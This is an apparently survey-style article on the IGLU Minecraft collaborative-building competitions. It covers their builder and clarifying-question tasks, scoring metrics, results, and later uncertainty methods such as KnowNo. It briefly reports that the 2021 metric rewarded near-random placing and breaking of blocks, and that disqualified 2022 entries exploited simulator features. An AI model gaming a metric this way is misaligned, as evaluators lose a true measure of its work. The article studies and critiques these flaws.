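Each task was scripted from recorded instructions. The episode began with the blocks from earlier instructions already in place, and the builder had to carry out the later instructions. A program then compared the result with a stored target.

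### Silent builders in 2021

The 2021 proposal included an architect that writes instructions, a silent builder that only follows them, and an interactive builder that can also ask questions. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers found the interactive builder too difficult and left it for future competitions. In the architect task, programs had to write the next instruction in a recorded game and were scored on how closely their words matched the human architect's. No team beat the organisers' baseline system.

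The silent builder's training reward depended on how closely its structure matched the target, regardless of the structure's position in the zone or the direction it faced. The builder gained 2 points for an action that improved the best match and lost 2 for one that worsened it. It lost 1 point for placing a stray block and gained 1 for removing one. One of the organisers' sample agents, trained on only a single structure that needed 18 blocks, learned to place 12 of them correctly.

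The winning team, Hybrid Intelligence, entered an agent that acted largely at random. A classifier picked out the colours mentioned in the dialogue, and the agent usually chose one of them when it switched blocks. The agent's completion score was 0.365, where 1 means every cell matches the target. The runner-up, NeuroAI, predicted the target structure from the dialogue and trained a policy to build it, but scored 0.34. Three judges compared videos of the two agents without knowing which was which, and strongly preferred Hybrid Intelligence's agent.

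The 2021 scoring probably helped the winner. In the 2022 plan, Kiseleva and colleagues explain that the metric used the builder's closest match to the target at any point in an episode, rather than the structure left at the end. An agent that keeps placing and breaking blocks passes through many arrangements, which gives it more chances at a close match. The organisers concluded that the metric favoured behaviour such as acting at random. The judges' votes don't rule out this problem, because the judges only chose which of two agents looked better.

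### What the organisers rebuilt

The 2021 environment used Malmo, a research platform for the real Minecraft game, and ran at about 200 steps a second. For 2022 the organisers wrote a simplified imitation of the game that ran at 17,000 steps a second, or 4,000 if it also had to draw what the builder saw. They used it to train a block-placing policy for a billion steps in 15 hours, which would have taken about 58 days at the old rate.

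The organisers also moved scoring to the end of the episode. They replaced the architect task with the contest on clarifying questions and collected single instructions instead of whole dialogues because this was faster. The new baseline could attempt structures it had never seen.

AIcrowd, the website that hosted the 2022 contest, offered $16,500 in prizes. The contest attracted 54 teams, 15 of which were active in the building task.

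### How the baseline turned words into blocks

*Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022) describes the baseline, which had three modules.

The first was a language module based on T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters. The researchers trained it further on the Minecraft dialogues to translate the architect's words into short commands. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other". The module wrote one command for the first block and three more for the blocks above it. A parser then turned these commands into positions in the building zone.

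This module was poorly equipped to detect unclear instructions. Its input didn't include the scene, so it had no direct way to detect that there were two towers. To make up for this, the researchers gave it the last three instructions along with the commands it had produced for them. They also deleted the human builders' messages from the training dialogues. If a builder had asked "which tower?" and the architect had replied "the yellow one", the training data would have included only the reply.

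The second module used fixed rules to put the blocks in order, from bottom to top and from left to right, and passed them on one at a time. Floating blocks needed extra steps because a new block must touch the ground or another block. The module first had the agent build a column up to the floating block. The agent then built a second column to stand on, removed the unwanted supports and took down the second column.

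The third module was the policy, which walked to the right place and added or removed a single block. It learned through reinforcement learning on random structures, without any language. A block earned a reward of 1 in the correct cell, 0.25 one cell away, and 0.05 two cells away. The reward was negative for a block more than three cells away. The policy earned an extra 0.5 for correctly placing a block under its feet, which helped it build tall structures, and 1 for correctly reporting that it had finished with a block.

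An early version of the policy handled almost 90% of single blocks correctly but completed only 25% of whole structures, even though it received the exact target positions. Because errors accumulate, a structure of 13 blocks will be perfect about one time in four if each block has an independent 90% chance of success.

Skrynnik and colleagues also measured how much of the shortfall in the score came from the policy. The complete system scored an average of 0.204 out of 1. When they replaced the policy with a perfect builder that put every block where the language module specified, the score rose only to 0.270. Most of the shortfall therefore arose before building began. The language module may have misread clear instructions, or some instructions may not have contained enough information, but these scores don't show which.

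### The F1 score

These scores, and the ones that decided the 2022 contest, are F1 scores. F1 takes into account both how many of the builder's changes were correct and how many of the required changes it made. A change is a block added or removed, and it counts as correct only if the cell and the colour are right. Let *B* be the number of changes the builder made, *T* the number the task required, and *C* the number of correct changes. Precision is *C*/*B*, recall is *C*/*T*, and F1 combines them:

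F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*C* / (*B* + *T*)

Suppose the architect wants a row of four red blocks. The builder places three, two of them in the right cells, and stops. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score is 4/7, or about 0.57. The builder gets no credit for blocks that were there at the start, unless the task was to remove them.

Suppose the builder makes a perfect west-to-east row of four red blocks but puts it one cell out of place. If the row is one cell too far east, three of the four blocks are still in target cells and the score is 0.75. If the row is one cell too far north, no block is in a target cell and the score is 0, the same score that four blocks scattered around the zone could get.

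Sometimes the low score is deserved, such as when the architect asked for the row to touch a tower. But if the zone is empty and the architect types only "build a row of four red blocks", both rows follow the instruction.

The organisers' accounts conflict on whether the final scoring allowed for such shifts. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) write in *IDAT*, a paper on IGLU's data and tools, that the offline scores make no allowance for them. Yet the procedure in their appendix finds the position where the built structure best overlaps the target. The training reward in the 2022 environment did allow for shifts.

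### The 2022 results

The organisers ran each builder twice on 96 tasks it had not seen, with more weight on tasks that required more changes.

| Entry | Approach | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | One network trained from start to finish | 0.254 |
| FelipeB | Baseline with a different language model | 0.178 |
| Chuang | Baseline with a video-generation model that predicts the target | 0.156 |
| Baseline | Three separate modules | 0.150 |

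A score of 0.254 is equivalent to making as many changes as the task required and getting about a quarter of them right. This was far better than chance. The notes published with the baseline, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, report that on a different set of tasks, a random agent scored 0.039 and the full baseline scored 0.258.

Happy Iglu's agent acted on the instruction without first writing out a list of blocks. A language model turned the instruction into a list of numbers, and an image network did the same for the current view. A third network combined these with a memory of earlier views and chose the next movement. The agent needed this memory because it could see only part of the scene at a time. To improve the memory, the team also trained the network to reconstruct the contents of the building zone from what the agent had seen.

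During training, the part of Happy Iglu's agent that estimated future reward received the true target and the current state of the whole zone. The part that chose actions did not, so the agent could still work in the test, where that information was unavailable. This design makes misunderstandings harder to study because the agent produced no list of predicted positions. The baseline does, so a researcher can check whether its language module picked the wrong tower.

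FelipeB's entry shows that better translation into commands could help only a little. A new language model raised the word overlap with the reference commands from 0.3 to 0.95, but F1 rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. The 0.95 was probably too high, because altered copies of training examples had ended up in the data used to check the model.

The organisers disqualified two other entries that replaced the learned policy with a fixed routine. The agent moved into a corner of the zone, so that its position was known, and then placed blocks by following a programmed sequence of moves without looking at the scene. This broke a rule against exploiting special features of the simulator.

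### Crowd workers try the builders

Mohanty and colleagues also recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the architect with three of the builders. The games ran on Greenlands, a platform that connected the agents to a Minecraft server. A worker could fly around, compare the target with the agent's work, type an instruction and end the turn. The agent then received the whole chat history and acted until it stopped or ran out of steps. The game continued until the worker declared the structure complete or gave up.

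Each of the 45 assignments consisted of two games with the same target but different agents. The workers did not know which agents they were playing with, and afterwards they chose the better one. Happy Iglu's agent won 17 of its 30 comparisons (57%), the baseline 15 of 28 (54%) and FelipeB's agent 13 of 32 (41%).

Mohanty and colleagues see some agreement between these choices and the F1 scores. Happy Iglu's agent, which had the highest F1, also came first with the workers, though it beat the baseline by only 7 to 6. Workers preferred the baseline to FelipeB's agent in 9 of 15 direct comparisons, even though FelipeB's agent had the higher F1. With so few games, all of these differences could be due to chance. The workers also could not say that two agents were equally good or equally bad.

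The comments are more informative. None of the agents completed the tasks or met the workers' expectations. Some ended their turns without doing anything, while others used the wrong colours or built in the wrong place. One worker got the three blue blocks they had asked for, but facing the wrong way. When the worker tried to correct this, the agent began placing and breaking blocks at random. Mohanty and colleagues noticed that in other games, too, agents followed the first few instructions to some extent but failed to follow later ones.

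These agents therefore couldn't rely on acting first and being corrected, which works only if the builder understands the correction. Asking questions might not have helped either, since they would still have had to act on the answers.

### Builder models since the competitions

Later researchers mostly left out the walking and focused on which blocks to place. In the most established test, a model reads a game from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus up to a point where the human builder acted, then predicts which blocks that person added or removed. A neural network from 2020 had an F1 score of 0.212. By 2024, GPT-4 had reached 0.390 with examples in its prompt, and Nebula, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the corpus, 0.392.

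*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) revised both the test and the training data. When the builder could place a structure anywhere on an empty floor, the new scoring program moves and turns the model's structure to find the best match before calculating F1. The row one cell too far north would then score 1. With this scoring and a cleaner set of test items, the 2020 network's score rose to 0.273 without any change to the network.

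The researchers also scored parts of each answer separately. The 2020 network had an F1 score of 0.624 for colours but only 0.277 for locations, so its main difficulty was working out where blocks should go. To teach this skill, the researchers generated simple artificial dialogues with many phrases about position. Their best model, Llama-CRAFTS, was trained on both human and artificial dialogues and received a fuller description of the game. It scored 0.530, about 0.06 above the previous best under the same scoring.

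Llama-CRAFTS's score is not directly comparable with Happy Iglu's 0.254, because Llama-CRAFTS did not have to walk, look around or recover from its own earlier mistakes. It is also a text-only model from 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

Cleaning the test removed many of the cases where a builder might need to ask. Of the 1,616 original items, Jayannavar and colleagues discarded 418 (26%) because it was unclear what the builder should do next. In some, the architect had given no new instruction, and in others the instruction lacked details, such as the size or colour of a rectangle. The model also never has to choose between acting and asking, because every item comes from a moment when the human builder had already decided to act.

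Other recent tests use general language models. In an experiment in *COCORELI* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude followed instructions for three multi-part shapes. Both got between 50% and 100% of the steps right, depending on the shape, but three shapes are too few to rank the models. *MineCEraft* (2026) evaluates language models as construction engineers in Minecraft. The agent uses a command that makes blocks appear instantly, so it doesn't have to walk to each spot.

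*CRAFT* (2026) divides the architect's role among three directors, each of whom sees only one side of the target. The builder has to combine their instructions into one structure, and what is on the left for one director may be on the right for another. If all three disagree, the builder is prompted to follow the most specific instruction.

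## The IGLU clarifying-question tasks

The 2022 contest on clarifying questions had two tasks. Given an architect's instruction and the blocks already in the building zone, a program had to predict whether a builder would find the instruction clear. For each unclear instruction, it also had to pick the best question from a list written by people. Crowd workers supplied the data for both tasks.

### How the organisers collected the questions

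The organisers first collected whole games in which architects and builders took turns. These contain 811 instructions and 126 clarifying questions. To collect more data, they cut the game down to a single exchange between two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who never spoke to each other. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*, describe the steps:

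1. A worker playing the architect enters a half-finished structure from one of the earlier games.
2. The architect adds and removes blocks for one minute, with no target to copy.
3. The architect describes these changes in writing so that someone else can repeat them.
4. A different worker, playing the builder, reads the instruction and either carries it out or marks it unclear and writes a question.

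The organisers put a compass on the ground to help workers describe positions. Mohanty and colleagues report in *IDAT* that architects also had to state which side they were looking from, and that builders started facing the same way. This reduced the risk that two people would mean different things by "right".

The organisers discarded instructions that had fewer than five words or weren't in English, and removed the work of people who kept submitting the same instruction. They also rejected submissions in which a builder marked an instruction as unclear but didn't write a question. These rules improved the quality of the data, but the length limit probably also removed some of the least complete instructions, since one like "Build a tower" would have been too short.

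After this cleaning, 8,136 instructions remained, with an average length of 18 words. Builders marked 1,056 of them (12.98%) as unclear and wrote one question for each. Most of the questions asked about colour, direction or position, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, give these examples:

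| Architect's instruction | Builder's question |
|---|---|
| "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally." | "Which color blocks?" |
| "Built yellow blocks across the north." | "How many yellow blocks should be built?" |
| "break three blue blocks and place two green ones." | "Where do I place two green ones?" |

In the first example, it is clear from the words alone that the colour is missing. In other cases, the builder had to look at the scene to notice the problem. One architect told the builder to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side", but the stack had four blocks, so the builder asked which three to destroy.

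An instruction can also have more than one gap. The order to break three blue blocks is ambiguous if the scene has more than three of them. The builder asked only about the green blocks, so the data contain only that question for this instruction.

### Why one label is not enough

To find out how far people agree about what is unclear, the organisers had three annotators recheck 100 randomly chosen instructions. Their agreement was only "fair", a term that covers scores from 0.21 to 0.40 on a widely used scale.

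The "unclear" label therefore means that one builder had a question. Another builder might have followed the same instruction without asking, or asked about something else. When a program's output differs from the label, the program may be wrong, or its output may match how another builder would have judged the instruction.

The "clear" label is also uncertain because a builder could guess what the architect meant, build the wrong thing and never find out, as the architect was no longer there to object. The instruction would still count as clear. Comparing the builder's structure with the architect's could reveal some of these mistakes, but the contest used only the builder's judgement.

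Builders also had little reason to consider carefully whether a question was worth asking. Nobody would answer it, and marking an instruction as unclear meant writing one sentence instead of building. In a real game, a builder who asked a question would have to interrupt someone and wait for a reply.

### When to ask

Predicting whether an instruction is clear is a yes-or-no classification task. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would be a misleading score because the test set has 1,129 clear instructions and only 164 unclear ones. A program that always answered "clear" would be right 87% of the time without identifying any of the unclear ones.

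The organisers used macro F1 instead, which calculates an F1 score for each label and averages the two. The formula is the same as for blocks in the building task. For the label "clear", it is twice the number of instructions the program correctly called clear, divided by the number it called clear plus the number that really were. A program that always answered "clear" would get:

F1 for "clear" = 2 × 1,129 / (1,293 + 1,129) = 0.93

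F1 for "unclear" = 0

Macro F1 = (0.93 + 0) / 2 = 0.47

The best entries scored between 0.75 and 0.77. A program could reach 0.75 by marking 160 test instructions as unclear, 92 of them correctly. Its F1 would be 0.57 for "unclear" and 0.94 for "clear". An agent relying on it would ask 68 questions that the human builders hadn't needed, and would miss 72 of the 164 instructions that they had wanted to ask about. The actual entries may have divided their errors differently, but an agent can score 0.75 and still ask many unnecessary questions and miss many needed ones.

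People might not have scored any higher. Suppose two people each mark the same share of instructions as unclear, *p*, and their agreement score is *k*. If one person's labels serve as predictions of the other's, the F1 scores are approximately:

F1 for "unclear" = *p* + *k*(1 − *p*)

F1 for "clear" = (1 − *p*) + *kp*

The average of the two is (1 + *k*)/2 for any *p*. "Fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40) therefore corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.60 to 0.70, below the best programs' scores.

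This comparison is rough, because a random sample of 100 instructions would include only about 13 that the original builders had marked as unclear. But a program could predict a builder's label better than another person can, because it learns from thousands of labels what builders usually find unclear, while a second person brings their own habits. The programs may also have learned the habits of particular workers, since only 230 people took part in the data collection.

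Mohanty and colleagues conclude from the scores that much room for improvement remains. Programs may be able to get better at deciding when to ask, but these labels may be too inconsistent to measure much further improvement. Collecting several judgements per instruction would help, because a program could then predict what share of builders would want to ask.

### What to ask

The second task used only the unclear instructions. For each one, the program received a list containing the question the builder had written about it and questions builders had written about other instructions. The program had to rank the list with the most suitable questions first.

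The score was the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the builder's own question, so it is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The MRR is the average over all the instructions. If a program puts the right question first for one instruction, second for another and fifth for a third, its score is:

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.57

The published results use MRR@20, which gives no credit when the right question ranks below twentieth. A program that always ranked the right question second would score 0.5.

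This method counts only the builder's own question as correct. Suppose the architect types "put a red block on the tower", there are two towers, and the builder asks "Which tower?" A program that ranks "Do you mean the blue tower or the yellow one?" first and "Which tower?" second would get only half the credit, although the architect could answer either question just as easily. The score therefore probably underestimates how often a program's first choice was useful.

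It may also overrate programs that have learned which questions are common, because a program can do fairly well by favouring short, general questions even if it doesn't understand the instruction.

### How the lowest F1 of the top three won

The organisers grouped macro F1 scores into seven bands, with lower limits of 0, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, and rounded each score down to its band's lower limit. A program that scored 0.82 therefore counted as 0.75. The organisers then ranked teams in the same band by MRR.

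AIcrowd's page for the contest explains that the organisers did not consider small improvements in F1 the best use of researchers' time. They also wanted teams to work on both tasks. The final results, from the organisers' 2023 review of the contest, show the effect of the bands:

| Entry | When to ask (macro F1) | Band | What to ask (MRR@20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly | 0.751 | 0.75 | 0.596 |
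| try1try | 0.766 | 0.75 | 0.592 |
| FelipeB | 0.761 | 0.75 | 0.550 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.732 | 0.65 | 0.341 |

All three winning teams had F1 scores in the 0.75 band, so their order depended on how well they ranked the questions. The team craftsmanfly won with the lowest F1 of the three. Its score was also the lowest of the seven between 0.751 and 0.766 listed in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023).

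Ignoring small differences in F1 was sensible because the labels are so noisy, but the bands made the score very sensitive near their edges. If craftsmanfly's errors were split roughly like those of the example program that scored 0.75, missing one more unclear instruction would have lowered its F1 by about 0.002. That would have moved it down to the 0.65 band, behind every team in the band above, no matter how well it ranked the questions.

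The top two teams' MRR scores also differed by only 0.004. With 164 unclear instructions, a team could add 0.006 to its score by ranking the right question first instead of second for two of them. The craftsmanfly team made 74 submissions and try1try made 39, so luck and repeated attempts may have decided the order.

Kiseleva and colleagues report that 19 teams beat the baseline at deciding when to ask, but only 10 beat it at choosing a question, which they take as a sign that choosing is harder. However, the winning teams improved much more at choosing a question, raising the MRR by 0.21 to 0.26, than at deciding when to ask, where they raised the F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03. The number of teams that beat a baseline also depends on how strong the baseline is and how many teams made a serious attempt.

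### Showing the program the scene

The baseline for deciding when to ask was BERT, a 2018 language model that the organisers trained further to classify instructions as clear or unclear from their wording. The best entries also used information about the blocks, either as text or as a three-dimensional grid.

The text version added an automatically generated description of the scene to the instruction. In an example from Mohanty and colleagues, the description gives the number of levels and the total number of blocks, and lists the blocks at each level by colour, such as three green blocks on the ground. Adding the description raised the macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.761.

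Shi and colleagues instead represented the building zone as a grid of 1,089 cells, each marked as empty or as one of the six colours. One network processed the grid while BERT processed the words. Further layers then combined the two, so that the representation of a word such as "tower" could draw on information about the cells, and vice versa. The program scored 0.757, almost the same as the text version.

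These gains are modest, given that whether an instruction is clear can depend on the scene. One reason may be that many gaps, such as a missing colour, are visible in the instruction alone. The text description of the scene was also too crude to resolve many of the other cases. For the stack of four red blocks, it could list a red block at each of four levels but could not show that the blocks formed a single column on the east side. Inconsistent labels would have limited the gains even with a perfect description.

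### Ranking the questions

The baseline for choosing a question was BM25, a formula that search engines use to match texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. It is poorly suited to clarifying questions, because they often ask about something the instruction doesn't mention. For example, "Which color blocks?" shares only the word "blocks" with its instruction.

Shi and colleagues improved on the baseline by ranking questions that shared no words with the instruction from shortest to longest, reasoning that short questions tend to be more general. They also removed punctuation and capitalization. Together these steps raised the MRR@20 to 0.388.

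This was better than any of the neural ranking models for which Shi and colleagues report scores. Two types of ready-made model trained for web search scored 0.222 and 0.280, and a combination of BM25 and one of them scored 0.306. The team did not know why the simple method did better. A possible reason is that web search models learn to find passages that answer a query, whereas this task requires finding what the query leaves out. The team also tried to train its own ranking model but found that the training set, which has only 892 unclear instructions, was too small.

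The most successful method in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* matched the winning team's MRR of 0.596 by getting more out of this small dataset in training. The program learned to score the builder's question higher than a sample of unrelated questions. It also received a short description of the scene, covering only blocks of one randomly chosen colour. Varying the colour kept the program from relying too heavily on any one detail.

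The developers then used three techniques to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a program memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones:

- **Data augmentation** creates altered copies of the training examples. The program replaced words with synonyms, and inserted, swapped or deleted words at random. Other teams changed the colours or split instructions into parts.
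- **Domain-adaptive training** gives the program additional practice on related text, in this case dialogues from the Minecraft corpus and other IGLU data.
- **Adversarial regularisation** makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words, choosing the changes that would most increase the program's error. The program then has to learn to give the right answer despite them.

Augmentation can mislabel examples in this task because one word can determine whether an instruction is clear. Deleting "yellow" from "put a red block on the yellow tower" makes the instruction ambiguous if there are two towers, but the altered copy would still be labelled clear. Changing the colours is safer, as long as the program makes the same change in the instruction, the question and the scene.

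A second method reached an MRR of 0.536. It combined a newer language model with a grid of the scene and averaged the predictions of ten versions of the program. It then removed any question that mentioned a colour found in neither the instruction nor the scene.

Both this rule and the preference for short questions rely on the program choosing from a list. An agent that wrote its own question would have little reason to ask about blue blocks in a scene without any. Some of the improvement in MRR therefore came from removing questions that were on the list only because builders had written them about other scenes.

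### Later results

The organisers' later papers do not report higher scores. The best results in the 2023 paper are a macro F1 of 0.761 and an MRR of 0.596, and *IDAT* reports averages of 0.76 and 0.58 for the top three teams. All of these results come from models that are small by current standards, so they are weak evidence of what today's language models could do with the same instructions.

Language models can now write questions themselves. Madge and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the related Minecraft Dialogue Corpus by stopping recorded games at points where a builder might need clarification and having several models continue as the builder. In one game, the human builder had guessed wrongly which block "the previous one" meant, whereas a model asked about it and offered two possible readings.

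The models asked about ambiguous references more often than the human builders had, but less often about uncertainty over the task as a whole. Human builders sometimes thought they had spotted a pattern and interrupted a series of instructions to ask questions such as "Are we repeating the structure?" None of the models did this. Models that reasoned step by step seemed to ask more questions, and more relevant ones, although only one person judged their relevance.

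The IGLU ranking task could not have revealed these differences because every program chose from the same kind of list. It also could not give credit for a question better than the one the builder had written.

### Why the organisers kept questions and building apart

The organisers originally wanted programs to write their own questions. In the plan for the 2022 competition, Kiseleva and colleagues proposed to score these by how closely they matched the builder's question in wording and meaning. The organisers later changed the task to ranking a list of questions. Mohanty and colleagues explain that ranking is easier than writing a question and has better-established scoring methods. When a program writes its own question, several different questions may be correct.

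Ranking makes scoring simpler, but several questions can still be correct, and the MRR counts only one as correct. Having people mark every acceptable question, as Madureira and Schlangen suggest for CoDraw, would have dealt with this but required more annotation.

The organisers have separated questions from building since the first competition, when they postponed the interactive builder. In their review of that competition, Kiseleva and colleagues explain that they preferred to study each part separately and combine them later. For 2022 they envisaged a system that would first check whether an instruction was clear. If it was, the builder would carry it out. If not, the system would ask a question and give the builder both the instruction and the answer.

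The split let language researchers take part without training an agent to move around a simulated world, and the question contest received 696 submissions, compared with 382 for the building task. The split also let the organisers see which part of the problem a program was good at. On AIcrowd's combined leaderboard, the entry with the best building score ranked only thirtieth in the question contest.

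The competition never combined building with asking questions. The building task involved following clear instructions, and the question contest ended once a program had ranked its list of questions. Nobody answered the questions, so one that would have prevented a serious mistake scored no higher than one that would have made no difference to the building, as long as each matched what a builder had written.

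The contest could not measure the burden of a question either. Wrongly marking a clear instruction as unclear lowered the F1 score by the same amount whether the interruption would have been trivial or annoying. Similarly, the penalty for missing an unclear instruction was the same whether the builder would probably have guessed right or had to start again.

The data could support a more direct test. Architects built their structures before describing them, so the intended result is on record even for instructions that builders found unclear. A person or a user simulator could use this record to answer a program's question. Researchers could then have the same builder attempt the task with and without the answer, and compare the F1 scores of the two structures. The difference would show how much the question helped, as long as the builder was able to act on the answer.

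## Noticing that an instruction is unclear

The classifiers in the IGLU contest predicted whether another builder had found an instruction unclear, but an agent following instructions has to judge whether it can tell what the person wants from what it has seen and heard so far.

### Looking or asking

An agent can be uncertain about the person's goal or about the scene. Suppose the builder can see both towers and the architect types "put a red block on the tower". The builder is uncertain about the goal and has to ask or guess, because walking around the towers won't reveal which one the architect means. Now suppose the architect types "put a red block on the yellow tower", but the builder can see only the blue one. The builder is uncertain about the scene, so it should look around before asking the architect.

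*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests how models handle uncertainty about a scene. The objects in its pictures are partly or fully hidden, so "cannot determine" is sometimes the right answer. It also tests whether models can choose a more useful viewpoint.

### Ways to measure uncertainty

A developer can train a classifier to label instructions as clear or unclear and build it into the agent. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the planner of a robot arm on 1,150 artificial dialogues. Before the arm moves, the planner labels the instruction "ambiguous" or "not ambiguous". If the instruction is ambiguous, the arm stays still and the robot asks a question. Otherwise, the planner checks that the object is present before the arm moves. All 11 of the robot's test tasks began with an ambiguous instruction, such as putting "the fruit" on a plate when there were several fruits,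 so success on them is little evidence that the robot would proceed without asking when an instruction was clear.

Another way is to list the candidate actions and check the probability a language model gives each one. The builder's model might give 0.7 to the yellow tower and 0.3 to the blue one. A simple rule would be to ask whenever the top two probabilities are close.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can estimate them by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it chooses each interpretation. If 14 of 20 runs choose the yellow tower and 6 choose the blue one, the estimates are again 0.7 and 0.3. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Robots That Ask For Help*, using 20 runs per decision and changing the examples in the prompt each time. The method often worked well, but it took 20 times as much computing. In some scenes, none of the 20 runs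 chose the right action, so its estimated probability was zero.

Entropy turns a whole list of probabilities into one measure of uncertainty. Multiply each probability by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For the two towers, this gives:

*H* = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

The entropy would be 0 if the builder were certain and 1 bit if both towers were equally likely. A 70% preference for one tower gives an entropy of about 0.88 bits, which is still close to the maximum for two options.

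Entropy can be too high if the list contains the same action in different words. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.35 to "put it on the yellow tower", 0.35 to "place it on top of the yellow tower" and 0.3 to "put it on the blue tower". The entropy of the three sentences is 1.58 bits, although the builder has only two towers to choose from. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier method that avoids this by grouping sentences with the same meaning before calculating entropy.

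These numbers all measure the model's uncertainty, which may not match the instruction's ambiguity. As Ding and colleagues point out, a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction and uncertain about a clear one. Entropy also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the goal from uncertainty about the scene. The builder's probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3 because the architect was vague, or because the builder can't see the towers' colours from where it is standing.

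### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

A developer using any of these measures has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this cut-off from past cases with known answers. In 2023, Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model.

In one KnowNo example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and KnowNo records the probability the model gives each one. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities than short ones.

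To set the cut-off, the developer collects calibration cases, which are scenes and instructions for which a person has marked the right option. Each case receives a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

A high score means that the model gave the right option a low probability. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and, for 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, takes the 90th. With *N* cases and an error rate of ε, the developer takes the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

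Suppose the 90th score is 0.75. In a new scene, KnowNo keeps every option that scores 0.75 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

| Option | Probability | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Metal bowl | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the probability cut-off were 0.35, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would act without asking.

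The method works because the new case is of the same kind as the 99 calibration cases. If its still unknown score were ranked with theirs from lowest to highest, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th calibration score is therefore at least 90%, and whenever that happens, the right option is among those KnowNo keeps.

### What the guarantee covers

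If the person always picks the right option when the robot asks, the robot will choose the right plan in at least 90% of new cases, even if the model's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still met its target of 85% correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

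The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of instructions are clear and the robot always gets those right, it can fail on half of the unclear ones and still reach 90%.

The rate also depends on which calibration cases the developer happens to collect. With 99 cases, the true success rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, so that the success rate would meet the target for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

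If a task had three steps, each with a separate 90% guarantee, and errors were independent, the robot would get all three right only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. The resulting cut-off covers all the steps together.

The guarantee holds only when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It does not apply if a cut-off set in a tidy kitchen is used in a cluttered workshop, or in the same kitchen under a new owner who gives vaguer instructions.

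Changing the model's settings can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets. It varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which controls how precisely the computer stores the model's numbers. Models tested at the settings used for calibration appeared substantially more reliable than they were at other settings.

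The right action may also be missing from the model's list, and no cut-off can recover an action the model never generated. Option E lets the person supply it, but only if KnowNo keeps E in the set. If KnowNo drops E, the robot either acts on a wrong option or offers the person only wrong ones.

Scene uncertainty can cause problems before the language model interprets the instruction. If the camera system misses the metal bowl, the scene description given to the model includes only one bowl, and the instruction appears clear. Ren and colleagues assume that the text fully describes the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out its chosen plan.

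### KnowNo's results on robots

In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about which object to move, how many (such as "a few blocks") or where to put them. Across these three settings, KnowNo came closest to the target success rate of 85%.

Ren and colleagues then tested two physical robots. One, an arm, sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The other moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a threshold. They chose the threshold so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation.

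| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

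Asking for help nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks the robot completed, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan as often as it was designed to, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

### What later work changed

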